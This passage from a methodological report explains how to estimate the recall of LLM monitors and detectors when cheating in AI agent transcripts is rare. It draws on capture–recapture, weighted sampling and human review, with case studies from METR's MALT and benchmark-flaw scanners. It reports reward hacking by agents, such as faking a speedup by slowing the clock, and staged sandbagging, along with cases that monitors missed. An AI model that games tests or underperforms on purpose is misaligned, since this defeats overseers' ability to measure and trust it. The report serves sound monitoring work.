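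Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield therefore argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) that researchers should choose the assumption first and defend it using what they know about the sources. They reanalysed four lists that together named 4,400 civilian casualties of the 1999 Kosovo war. If the lists have no highest-order interaction, the estimated total is 16,941 (95% interval 5,304 to 28,579). They preferred to assume only that two of the lists were independent, because two organisations had compiled them from separate interviews with refugees across similar areas. Those lists had 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 9,691 (95% interval 8,074 to 11,308).

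Two earlier studies using other data had estimated 8,000 and 12,000 casualties. These figures fit the smaller estimate better, though their intervals were wide. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues also tested how slight dependence between the two lists would change the estimate. If the odds of being on one list were 30% lower for people missing from the other, the estimate would rise to 12,942.

An evaluator can do the same for A and B by multiplying the estimated misses by an assumed *odds ratio*, which is the odds that B catches an event A caught, divided by the odds that B catches an event A missed. A ratio of 2 turns 8 misses into 16. With four or more detectors, the corresponding quantity is a ratio of odds ratios or something even more complicated, and few people could say what value is reasonable. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) makes the same point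 and adds that standard log-linear models require every pattern of detections to be possible. When events are rare, some patterns are likely to have no events. With 10 events instead of 100, the average number of events that only C finds would be below one, and if that number is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed events.

### Comparisons with known answers

Software inspection offers some of the clearest tests because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know. Briand and colleagues used eight sets of results from inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA. One document had 29 known defects and another had 27. For the others, the researchers counted defects that turned up later in development. They calculated estimates for every possible group of inspectors on each document and compared them with the known totals.

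Most estimates were too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods had a median error of 5% to 16%. These methods allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, which mattered more than allowing for differences between inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommended a *jackknife* estimator, which estimates the total from how many defects the group would miss if each inspector in turn were left out. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally gave more than double the true number.

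In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the estimates tend to be too low, and improved them with a correction based on past experience. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report that most evaluations favoured the same jackknife method, but that people had little experience of using it in practice.

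Researchers screening literature have to decide when to stop reading. They may have thousands of abstracts, sometimes with fewer than 1% relevant, and software ranks the unread ones by likely relevance. Stopping after 50 or 200 irrelevant abstracts in a row often misses too many relevant ones. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) instead combine an ensemble of classifiers with Chao's estimator and stop when the estimate suggests that they have found enough relevant abstracts. The rule performed well on several datasets in their simulations.

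They also describe an older rule that makes one of the two searches random. A person reads random documents until they find 10 relevant ones, then the software searches from scratch until it has found the same 10. Because every relevant document had the same chance of being among the 10, shared blind spots can't bias the comparison. If only 1% of documents are relevant, however, the person would have to read about 1,000 to find the first 10.

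### Language models as the searchers

There are few published uses of capture–recapture on language-model detectors from 2025 or 2026, but *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides data for trying the method. The researchers asked coding agents to find bugs in old versions of 20 software projects and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the pace of those fixes, they estimated that the maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the old bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten.

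Treating the agents and the maintainers as two separate searches gives a far larger number. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort reported 8,285 bugs and found 20.8% of those the maintainers fixed. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate would then be about 40,000 bugs, or 34,000 if 85% of the findings are real, the share evaluators confirmed across models. Both figures are probably too high, because agents and maintainers tend to find different types of bug. Comparing two runs of one model would probably give too low a total, because even within the same type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes.

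Different language models may not be independent enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated another model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a different problem. An AI agent was told to estimate how many unique documents a group of sources contained by using capture–recapture on their overlap. It named the method but scaled up from a small sample instead.

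### When to report the estimate

The two-detector estimate is useful as a lower bound when people have adjudicated the flags and any dependence between the detectors probably comes from shared strengths, as is reasonable to expect of two language-model scanners with similar prompts. In the table's example, the evaluator could report that there are probably at least 86 events and that A's recall is at most about 93%. This bound is weak, since the detectors had already found 84 events, but it is better than treating those 84 as the complete list. The estimate is also unstable when the detectors share few events. If A found 8 events and B found 6, an overlap of 4 would give a total of 12, while an overlap of 6 would give 8.

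The evaluator shouldn't call the estimate a lower bound if the detectors were built to find different kinds of cheating, or if it comes from a log-linear model whose estimate could be too high. The evaluator should never put raw flags into the formula. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise giving no estimate when nobody can defend a particular assumption about the unseen events. The evaluator can still report how many events the detectors found, and can learn about the rest by reading a random sample of the transcripts that no detector flagged.

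## Where should a limited number of human checks go?

Reading transcripts to find the events that every detector missed is slow. At ten minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take one person about a month, so it matters which ones people read.

### Why random reading is wasteful

Of 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from the worked example, about 10 would contain cheating. If A flagged 8 of those 10, its true recall could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Reading the other 990 would add nothing to the estimate of recall.

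Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the number of random checks needed:

checks = recall × (1 − recall) / (prevalence × standard error²)

To estimate A's recall with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs 0.16 / (0.01 × 0.0025), or 6,400, checks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the evaluator needs 64,000. Estimating A's accuracy takes far fewer checks because every checked transcript counts towards it. About 215 checks would give a standard error of 1 percentage point.

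### Sampling by flag pattern

The evaluator already knows that some transcripts are far more likely than others to contain cheating. *Stratified sampling* divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. A natural way to group them is by which detectors flagged each transcript.

The Horvitz–Thompson method corrects for the unequal checking rates by weighting each checked transcript by the inverse of its group's rate. If people checked one in four transcripts in a group, each checked transcript counts as four.

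| Flagged by | Transcripts | Checked | Weight | Events found | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| Only A | 228 | 57 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Only B | 109 | 109 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither | 9,613 | 1,202 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The evaluator then calculates both measures from the weights:

recall = weight of checked events that the detector flagged / weight of all checked events

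precision = weight of checked events that the detector flagged / weight of all checked units that it flagged

A's recall is (48 + 32) / 100, or 80%, and its precision is 80 / (50 + 4 × 57), or 29%. Without the weights, its precision would appear to be 56 out of 107, or 52%. The Begg–Greenes correction described earlier does the same thing with only two groups, the units one detector flagged and those it didn't.

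*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a tool built at Australia's central bank. In a simulation from the paper, drawing 60 cases from each of 10 strata cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. A study covered in the next section, of scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks, also sampled this way.

A weighted sample also avoids bias against detectors added later. Each of the four events that detector D found outside the pool of A and B has a one-in-eight chance of being checked and counts as eight events if it is, so the estimate of how many such events D found is correct on average.

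### The transcripts that neither detector flagged

The last group in the table is the hard one. Suppose people have checked all 387 flagged transcripts and confirmed 92 cases of cheating. They then check a random 300 of the 9,613 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating.

A and B may have missed some events, even though the simplest estimate from 300 clean transcripts is zero. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contained cheating, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of checks gives approximately the same bound.) One per cent of the 9,613 unflagged transcripts is 96 missed events, so the combined recall of A and B could be as low as 92 out of 188, or 49%.

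If one of the 300 transcripts contains cheating, it stands for 32 events, and the estimated recall falls from 100% to 74%. The upper bound rises to about 150 missed events, which would mean a recall of 38%. The true recall is 92%. The sample contains none of the 8 hidden events about 78% of the time, so the evaluator will usually report "at least 49%" and otherwise 74% or less.

More checks raise the recall that the evaluator can claim, provided that nobody finds an event.

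| Combined recall to support | Missed events allowed | Clean checks needed | Chance of finding no event if 8 are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 | 310 | 77% |
| 70% | 39 | 730 | 53% |
| 80% | 23 | 1,250 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 2,800 | 6% |

To support a claim of at least 80% recall, reviewers need about 1,250 checks that find no events, but two times out of three they would find one before finishing. If they find one event, the same claim takes about 1,980 checks in total. The evaluator should choose the number of checks in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too optimistic.

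A third detector helps find hidden events but does little to rule them out. Detector C flagged 100 of the 9,613 transcripts, and those 100 are worth reading because they contain 4 of the 8 hidden events. But the other 9,513 transcripts remain unflagged, and supporting a recall of 80% for all three detectors together would still take about 1,190 clean checks.

### Using the detectors' scores

Many detectors also produce a score, so an evaluator can tell a transcript that fell just below the threshold for flagging from one that fell far below it. *Importance sampling* gives each transcript its own chance of being checked, higher for those that matter more to the estimate, and then weights the results as before.

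Suppose the scores divide the unflagged transcripts into 613 near misses, which contain 6 of the hidden events, and 9,000 low-scoring ones, which contain the other 2. The evaluator has 300 checks.

| Near misses checked | Low scores checked | Standard error of estimated missed events |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 281 | 16 |
| 93 | 207 | 11 |
| 280 | 20 | 30 |

The first row splits the checks in proportion to group size, so it does about as well as random sampling. The second is the best possible split, with each group's share proportional to its size times the square root of its event rate. It halves the variance, so 300 checks give about the same precision as 600 random ones. But more than two-thirds of the checks still go to the low-scoring transcripts. The third split is worse than random sampling because a single event found among the 20 low-scoring transcripts checked would count as 450 events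 in the estimate.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares how efficiently these methods estimate a classifier's error rate. Efficiency is measured relative to random sampling, so a value of 8 means random sampling would need about eight times as many labels to be equally precise.

| Data and share of errors | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
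|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Private data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The gains depend on how well the scores and groups predict errors. In the digit data, grouping items by the classifier's predicted digit did not help on its own. In the breast cancer data, the scores predicted errors poorly, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Combining grouping with importance sampling usually gave some protection against poorly chosen groups or scores.

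Pinterest uses importance sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more heavily on risky posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score.

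#### Learning from each batch

The best sampling chances depend on how likely each unit is to contain the event, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. In *adaptive importance sampling*, the evaluator starts from the detector's scores, has people label a small batch, uses the labels to improve the estimated chances, and then draws the next batch.

*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) applied this to software that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Its method needed up to 83% fewer labels than earlier methods for the same accuracy. The largest reduction came on data with about 3,000 non-matches for every match.

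Their 2020 method, which handles more kinds of measure, had the lowest error or tied for it on six of seven datasets. On one dataset with about 1,075 non-matches per match, random and simple stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods based on importance sampling. The advantage shrank when the classes were closer to balanced. Adapting the sampling added little when the original scores already gave good estimates of each unit's chance of being a match.

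Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, used a similar approach on image categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. They report needing up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, and estimated F1 from as few as 100 labels with a standard error of about 0.07. They saved labels by first sampling only the images with the highest scores, then widening the range after each batch. They acknowledge that this can undersample events the classifier missed, and accept a slight bias in return for much less variance. That trade may be sensible for estimating F1 but not for finding blind spots.

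#### Why every transcript needs a chance

An event with no chance of being checked can never enter the estimate, however many labels the evaluator collects. Even the formula for the best sampling probabilities can exclude events this way, because it never samples a unit to which the model assigns zero probability of an event. Marchant and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that the estimate may then never converge on the true value.

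Their solution is to draw a fixed share of the sample uniformly at random from all units. If an evaluator with 1,000 checks uses 200 of them this way, each of the 10,000 transcripts has at least about a 2% chance of being checked, so no event found in the sample counts as more than about 50 events in the estimate.

Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, also distrust scores near 0 or 1, because models are often overconfident there. Before choosing what to check, they move every predicted probability a tenth of the way towards 50%, so a prediction of 0.01% becomes about 5%. That is a large increase when only 1% of units contain the event, so a smaller shift might suit rare events better.

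They also recommend *Poisson sampling*, which selects each unit for checking independently of the others. Unlike ordinary importance sampling, it can guarantee that some units are checked, and its estimate becomes exact if people check everything. The number of checks varies a little from one sample to the next, so the evaluator needs to keep some checks in reserve.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

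If the evaluator only wants to know how common cheating is, a cheap LLM judge can label every transcript, and a few human labels can correct the resulting estimate for the judge's errors.

#### The Rogan–Gladen formula

If the evaluator knows the judge's recall and specificity, the *Rogan–Gladen formula* converts its flag rate into an estimate of prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

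Detector A flags 2.78% of transcripts. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%, which is correct. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.0% | 1.00% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 0.36% |
| 80% | 98.5% | 1.63% |
| 80% | 97.0% | Below zero |
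| 70% | 98.0% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 98.0% | 0.89% |

An error of half a point in A's specificity changes the prevalence estimate far more than an error of ten points in its recall, because most of A's flags are false alarms and the formula subtracts them. Measuring specificity to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 event-free transcripts. With 300, the margin is about 1.6 points, and the estimated prevalence could be anything from zero to 3%.

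An evaluator who has checked all of A's flags doesn't have this problem, because they know the number of false alarms. The formula is riskiest when the specificity comes from another batch of transcripts, so Dobi and colleagues estimate their LLM's error rates on a random part of the same daily sample. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the formula only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the LLM's results differ too much from human ones. For detector A, the false-positive rate is 72% of the measured prevalence.

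#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates how common the event is without separate estimates of recall and specificity. The evaluator takes the judge's flag rate over all transcripts, has people label a random sample, and adds the sample average of the human label minus the judge's verdict.

In a random sample of 1,000, A would raise about 20 false alarms and miss 2 events. It therefore overcounts by 18, or 1.8% of the sample, and subtracting this from 2.78% gives about 1%. Zhang and Martinez explain that the method is valid because the evaluator draws the sample at random, and that it requires no assumption about how the judge errs. Labels that people collected for other reasons can't replace the random sample.

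The estimate is right on average, but here judge A makes it less precise. The standard error is 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the human labels alone, because A makes mistakes on 2.18% of transcripts and only 1% contain cheating. A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. For A, the best weight is about 0.29, which lowers the standard error to 0.28, barely better than using the human labels alone.

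#### Putting limits on the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prevalence and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best fit both the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the items without human labels. To try to get more information from those verdicts, the method only considers error rates within a plausible range, which it calculates from the human labels. By default, this range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate.

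Suppose people label 1,000 random transcripts, and A flags 8 of the 10 events and 20 of the 990 others. The method would then limit A's recall to about 60–88% and its false-positive rate to about 1.6–2.7%. With fewer labels, the ranges would be wider and have less effect.

According to the paper's formulas, combining 1,000 human labels with A's verdicts on the other 9,000 transcripts is as good as having about 1,250 human labels if A's error rates are unknown, and 3,000 if they are known exactly. But fixing the error rates at wrong values creates a bias that more data can't remove. At a prevalence of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate causes 99 times as much bias as the same error in the assumed recall.

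The measured gains are modest. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the other methods that didn't divide the data into groups. Estimating the judge's errors separately at different confidence levels reduced this error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The theory assumes fixed limits, but the tested method calculates its limits from the same labels it uses for the estimate.

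### When the reviewers make mistakes

All these methods treat human labels as correct. Labeling errors distort the estimates most among unflagged transcripts, where each label has a large weight. If reviewers wrongly see cheating in 1% of transcripts that contain none, they would report about three false events in a sample of 300 unflagged transcripts. Each would count as 32 events in the estimate, so the evaluator would conclude that A and B had missed 96 nonexistent events. Even an error rate of 0.1% would add about 10 false events on average, more than the 8 real events that A and B missed.

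Reviewers will report few events in this group, so having a second and third person read each one takes little extra work. Dobi and colleagues similarly send the violations that most affect their estimate to experts when it jumps. A second opinion helps less if the reviewers share a misunderstanding of the rules, so the evaluator should first settle what counts as cheating.

Events that reviewers miss cause the opposite error. If A and B had missed 50 events and reviewers recognised only half of them, the detectors' combined recall would appear to be 79% instead of 65%. Reviewers may well miss more events in unflagged transcripts, especially if they know that no detector flagged them. They may also be too ready to confirm an event when they see that two detectors flagged it, which would make the detectors look more precise than they are.

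*Blinding* reduces both risks. Reviewers don't see which detectors flagged a transcript, its scores or an LLM judge's explanations, and they read flagged and unflagged transcripts in one shuffled queue. Mixing the groups also keeps reviewers alert, since a queue of only unflagged transcripts would contain almost no cheating. Blinding slows review, because an explanation that points to the suspicious message can save a lot of reading. One compromise is to reveal the explanation only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

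Blinding doesn't help reviewers recognise cheating that is hard to spot. The evaluator can measure how often reviewers miss cheating by putting some confirmed events back in the queue. This tends to underestimate the miss rate, because someone has already recognised those events once.

### How to spend 1,000 checks

The best allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To estimate a detector's recall, Poms and colleagues build on a formula by Sawade and others. A unit's chance of being checked should be proportional to the square root of the probability that it contains the event, multiplied by one minus the detector's recall if the detector flagged it, or by the recall if it didn't. For A's recall, this would put 35 of the 1,000 checks on transcripts that both A and B flagged, 62 on those only A flagged, 104 on those only B flagged and 799 on the rest.

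An evaluator who also wants to know the detectors' precision, find more of the cheating and measure the reviewers' errors needs a compromise.

| Group | Transcripts | Checks | Events likely to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A and B | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Flagged by A but not B | 228 | 114 | 16 |
| Flagged by B but not A | 109 | 109 | 12 |
| Flagged only by C | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Flagged by none | 9,513 | 600 | 0 |
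| Second and third readings | | 77 | |

1. Write down what counts as cheating, save a fixed copy of the transcripts and run all three detectors on it.
2. Sort the transcripts into the groups above, and draw the required number from each at random. Record every transcript's chance of being drawn. If the detectors give useful scores, favour near misses in the last group, but leave every transcript a reasonable chance.
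3. Shuffle all 923 transcripts into one queue and remove everything the detectors wrote about them.
4. Give every reported event from the last two groups to a second reviewer. Spend the other extra readings on a random selection of the rest, and use a third reviewer to settle disagreements.
5. Weight each transcript by the inverse of its chance of being drawn, and calculate precision and recall.
6. Calculate the upper bound on missed events for the last group, and report recall as a range.

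In the most likely outcome, the weighted total is 96 events, and the 600 transcripts checked from the last group contain none. A's precision is then 29%. The 95% bound allows up to 47 more events in the last group, so A's recall is between 56% and 83%. Checking only half of the flags from A alone and C alone adds a standard error of about six events to the total, which is small compared with the 47. If the 600 transcripts contain one event, it counts as 16 in the weighted total, and the estimate of A's recall falls to 71%.

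Such an event may also reveal a kind of cheating that no detector was looking for. The evaluator can write a new search for that kind of cheating and read the transcripts it finds. Estimating how much cheating remains after the new search requires a fresh random sample. Reusing the old sample would make the estimate too low, because the search was written to find an event in that sample.

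## What happened when scanners were tested on AI agent transcripts?

Researchers have tested LLM scanners on thousands of real agent transcripts. The recall figures they report measure different things, because recall depends on how people found the true events and whether anyone read the transcripts that looked clean.

### A collection of known reward hacks

In October 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR had started using LLM monitors to look for reward hacking and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It created MALT because it had no labelled transcripts for checking whether the monitors worked.

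| Group | Transcripts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171, including 103 reward hacks | Searches, then human review |
| Runs in which the model had instructions to misbehave | 1,505 | The instructions, then human review |
| Reviewed benign runs | 1,014 | People who read them |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No sign of misbehaviour, but no careful check |

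METR searched for reward hacks by looking for suspicious scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having language models classify some transcripts. A person then confirmed each case. The 103 hacks are therefore a list of known positives, and a monitor's recall is the share of them it flags.

This probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because keywords and language models tend to find hacks that are also easy for a monitor to catch. Suspicious scores are more independent because they don't depend on the transcript's text, but they only reveal hacks that changed the score.

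The monitors were simple programs that split each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk for context, and asked a language model for a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% is based on 103 hacks, so sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 80% to 92%.

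A false-positive rate of 5% is high for rare events. In 10,000 transcripts with 100 hacks, this monitor would catch 87 and raise 495 false alarms, so its precision would be 15%. Reading all 582 flags at ten minutes each would take 97 hours. On MALT's 103 hacks and 1,014 reviewed benign runs, the same error rates give 64% precision, because hacks make up 9% of that set rather than 1%.

At 1% prevalence, half of the flags would be right only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.9% with no loss of recall. Raising the threshold may not achieve this, because METR found that the monitors seldom used the middle of the scale. If most false alarms score 10, even the strictest threshold would still flag them.

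#### What the benign runs show

Contractors read the 1,014 benign runs, and METR tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed. This was a good decision because METR expects about 6% of the 8,229 presumed benign runs, or roughly 490 transcripts, to be mislabeled. If a monitor flagged 87% of those, scoring it on the presumed benign runs would add about five percentage points to its apparent false-positive rate, as much as the whole allowance.

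The same 6% also affects recall. The mislabelled runs could contain any of the behaviours that METR labels, some of which are mild. But if even one in five contained a reward hack, MALT would have about as many unlisted hacks as listed ones. A monitor that caught 87% of the listed hacks and 40% of the unlisted ones would then have a true recall of about 64%.

The main test also left out runs with other labels, such as hardcoding answers or trying to guess a key by brute force. In a real search, the monitor would also have to distinguish these runs from reward hacking, and would probably raise more false alarms.

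The 78% figure for sandbagging means something different, because it is recall on positives that were nearly all staged. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. METR describes many of the staged cases as obvious, and it found no natural examples of severe sandbagging. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the monitors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but were about as good as before at detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

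Monitors also missed some blatant hacks. In one task, an agent had to make a program run faster. It instead replaced the clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed, so the program appeared to be a thousand times faster. A comment in the code even described the trick. The monitor o4-mini gave this run a score of 0 and wrote that there was no tampering with timers. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, other methods also turned up obvious hacks that the monitors had not flagged. METR thinks better prompts and newer models would help, since it gave every monitor the same basic prompt.

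### Two scanners and four kinds of flaw

An evaluator who also samples unflagged transcripts can estimate recall on events that nobody had listed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, with scanners that look for four kinds of flaw in the tests given to agents.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer leakage | The code that draws a chart already contains the labels that the agent should find by running an analysis |
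| Tool failure | An agent fails because a package is missing or a website is down |
| Easy guessing | An agent reports a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the analysis |
| Unclear answer format | The scoring accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue" |

Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scanned the transcripts with the same prompts and graded them from 0 to 3. A grade of 2 or more meant a clear flaw. People graded transcripts on the same scale.

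Mohl and colleagues improved the scanners' prompts on one set of transcripts, then froze the prompts and tested the scanners on another set. Natural flaws were so rare in the first set that they planted extra ones, but they excluded these from all results. Planting was also of limited use. An agent given the correct solution often did the task honestly anyway, so the transcript showed no leak for a scanner to find.

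The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each kind of flaw, then weighted the results using the method in the previous section. Recall therefore covers every flaw that reviewers could recognise in a transcript, including those neither scanner flagged.

#### Did combining the scanners help?

Mohl and colleagues tried two ways of combining the scanners. One flags a transcript if either scanner does. The other averages the two grades, rounds down and flags the transcript if the result is at least 2. The averaging rule is slightly more lenient than requiring both scanners to flag, because grades of 3 and 1 average to 2. Each cell below gives recall, specificity and F1.

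| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either flags | Averaged grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | 0.70 / 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.96 / 0.49 |
| Tool failure | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.92 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.83 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.97 / 0.13 |
| Easy guessing | 0.93 / 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.94 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.96 / 0.63 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 / 0.97 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.87 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.98 / 0.22 |

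By F1, a combination beat both scanners on only one of the four flaws, although Mohl and colleagues write that the combinations often did better than either scanner alone. That flaw was unclear answer formats, where accepting either flag scored 0.40 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.37, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. On the other three flaws, GPT-5.4 did at least as well as both combinations.

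The claim holds better for recall or specificity alone, but a lenient vote almost automatically raises recall, and a strict vote does the same for specificity. Accepting either flag gives clearly the highest J (recall plus specificity minus one) for unclear formats, at 0.48 against 0.34 for Sonnet 4.6, and leads by 0.01 for answer leakage. GPT-5.4 alone has the highest J for the other two.

Averaging the scanners' grades for answer leakage gave an F1 of 0.59 on the transcripts used to improve the prompts, compared with 0.51 and 0.49 for the individual scanners. This gain disappeared on the test set.

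#### Why the scanners disagreed

The two models often disagreed because one of them misinterpreted the benchmark. In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce published research, which includes setting up the software. GPT-5.4 often labelled setup problems as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as intended. In Tau2-bench, a service agent talks with a customer. GPT-5.4 treated an order number that came up in one conversation as a leaked answer and gave the transcript a 3. Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer both gave it a 0.

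Mohl and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between grades more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means the grades are identical, and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance. The two models had a kappa of 0.18 on tool failures. Repeated runs of the GPT-5.4 leakage scanner had a kappa of 0.74, so rerunning one model gives much less variety than adding a second.

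Disagreements like these are useful because a person can settle many of them by reading about how the benchmark works. Each misunderstanding affects a whole benchmark, so fixing it could remove many false alarms. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable software, both scanners flagged almost every transcript as possible answer leakage. The task requires agents to look for hidden information, so agreement between the scanners did not prevent false alarms there.

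#### Did they miss the same flaws?

If the scanners' misses were independent, both would miss 0.30 × 0.58, or 17%, of the answer leaks, so accepting a flag from either scanner should catch 83%. In the test, it caught 75%. The predictions below use the rounded recalls in the table above.

| Flaw | Combined recall if misses are independent | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer leakage | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63–0.88 |
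| Tool failure | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.45–1.00 |
| Easy guessing | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.40–0.89 |

All four predictions fall within the intervals, so we can't tell from these figures whether the scanners share blind spots. The raw counts for answer leakage are more informative. Mohl and colleagues report how many confirmed leaks each scanner and each combination of scanners caught, and subtracting these counts gives the number of leaks with each pattern of flags.

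| Flagged by | Leaks in the development set | Leaks in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 of 16 (75%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Only GPT-5.4 | 5 of 19 (26%) | 21 of 92 (23%) |
| Only Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Neither | 12 of 250 (5%) | 9 of 189 (5%) |

The development set is the better place to look for shared misses because it was a random sample and reviewers graded 298 of its 299 transcripts for leakage without seeing any scanner output. GPT-5.4 missed 15 of the 32 leaks and Sonnet 4.6 missed 17. If those misses were independent, they would have had about 8 in common. They had 12, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. This is barely large enough to detect with 32 leaks, but the test set shows a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.6 caught 31 of the 52 test-set leaks that GPT-5.4 caught and only 1 of the 10 that GPT-5.4 missed.

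These counts also allow a small test of capture–recapture. In the development set, GPT-5.4 caught 17 leaks and Sonnet 4.6 caught 15, including 12 that GPT-5.4 also caught. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 17 × 15 / 12, or about 21 leaks. Together the scanners found 20 different leaks, so the estimate implies that they missed about one. They actually missed 12, so the estimate is correct as a lower bound but almost useless.

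When both scanners call a transcript clean, that is also weak evidence that it contains no rare event. In the development set, both scanners cleared 250 transcripts. Of these, 238 were free of leaks, but the other 12 accounted for more than a third of all the leaks.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found something similar with two LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs about whether the agent had hacked the reward. People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts, and 25 remained after unclear cases were dropped. The judges agreed on 23 of these, but the human label contradicted their shared verdict on 5. Each judge made 6 errors in total, so if their errors were independent, they would be expected to share only one or two. The runs were mostly difficult ones, chosen especially from those on which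 the judges had disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary runs is probably much lower. *BAITBENCH* therefore treats this as a targeted audit and doesn't use it to estimate the judges' accuracy.

#### How far to trust the recall figures

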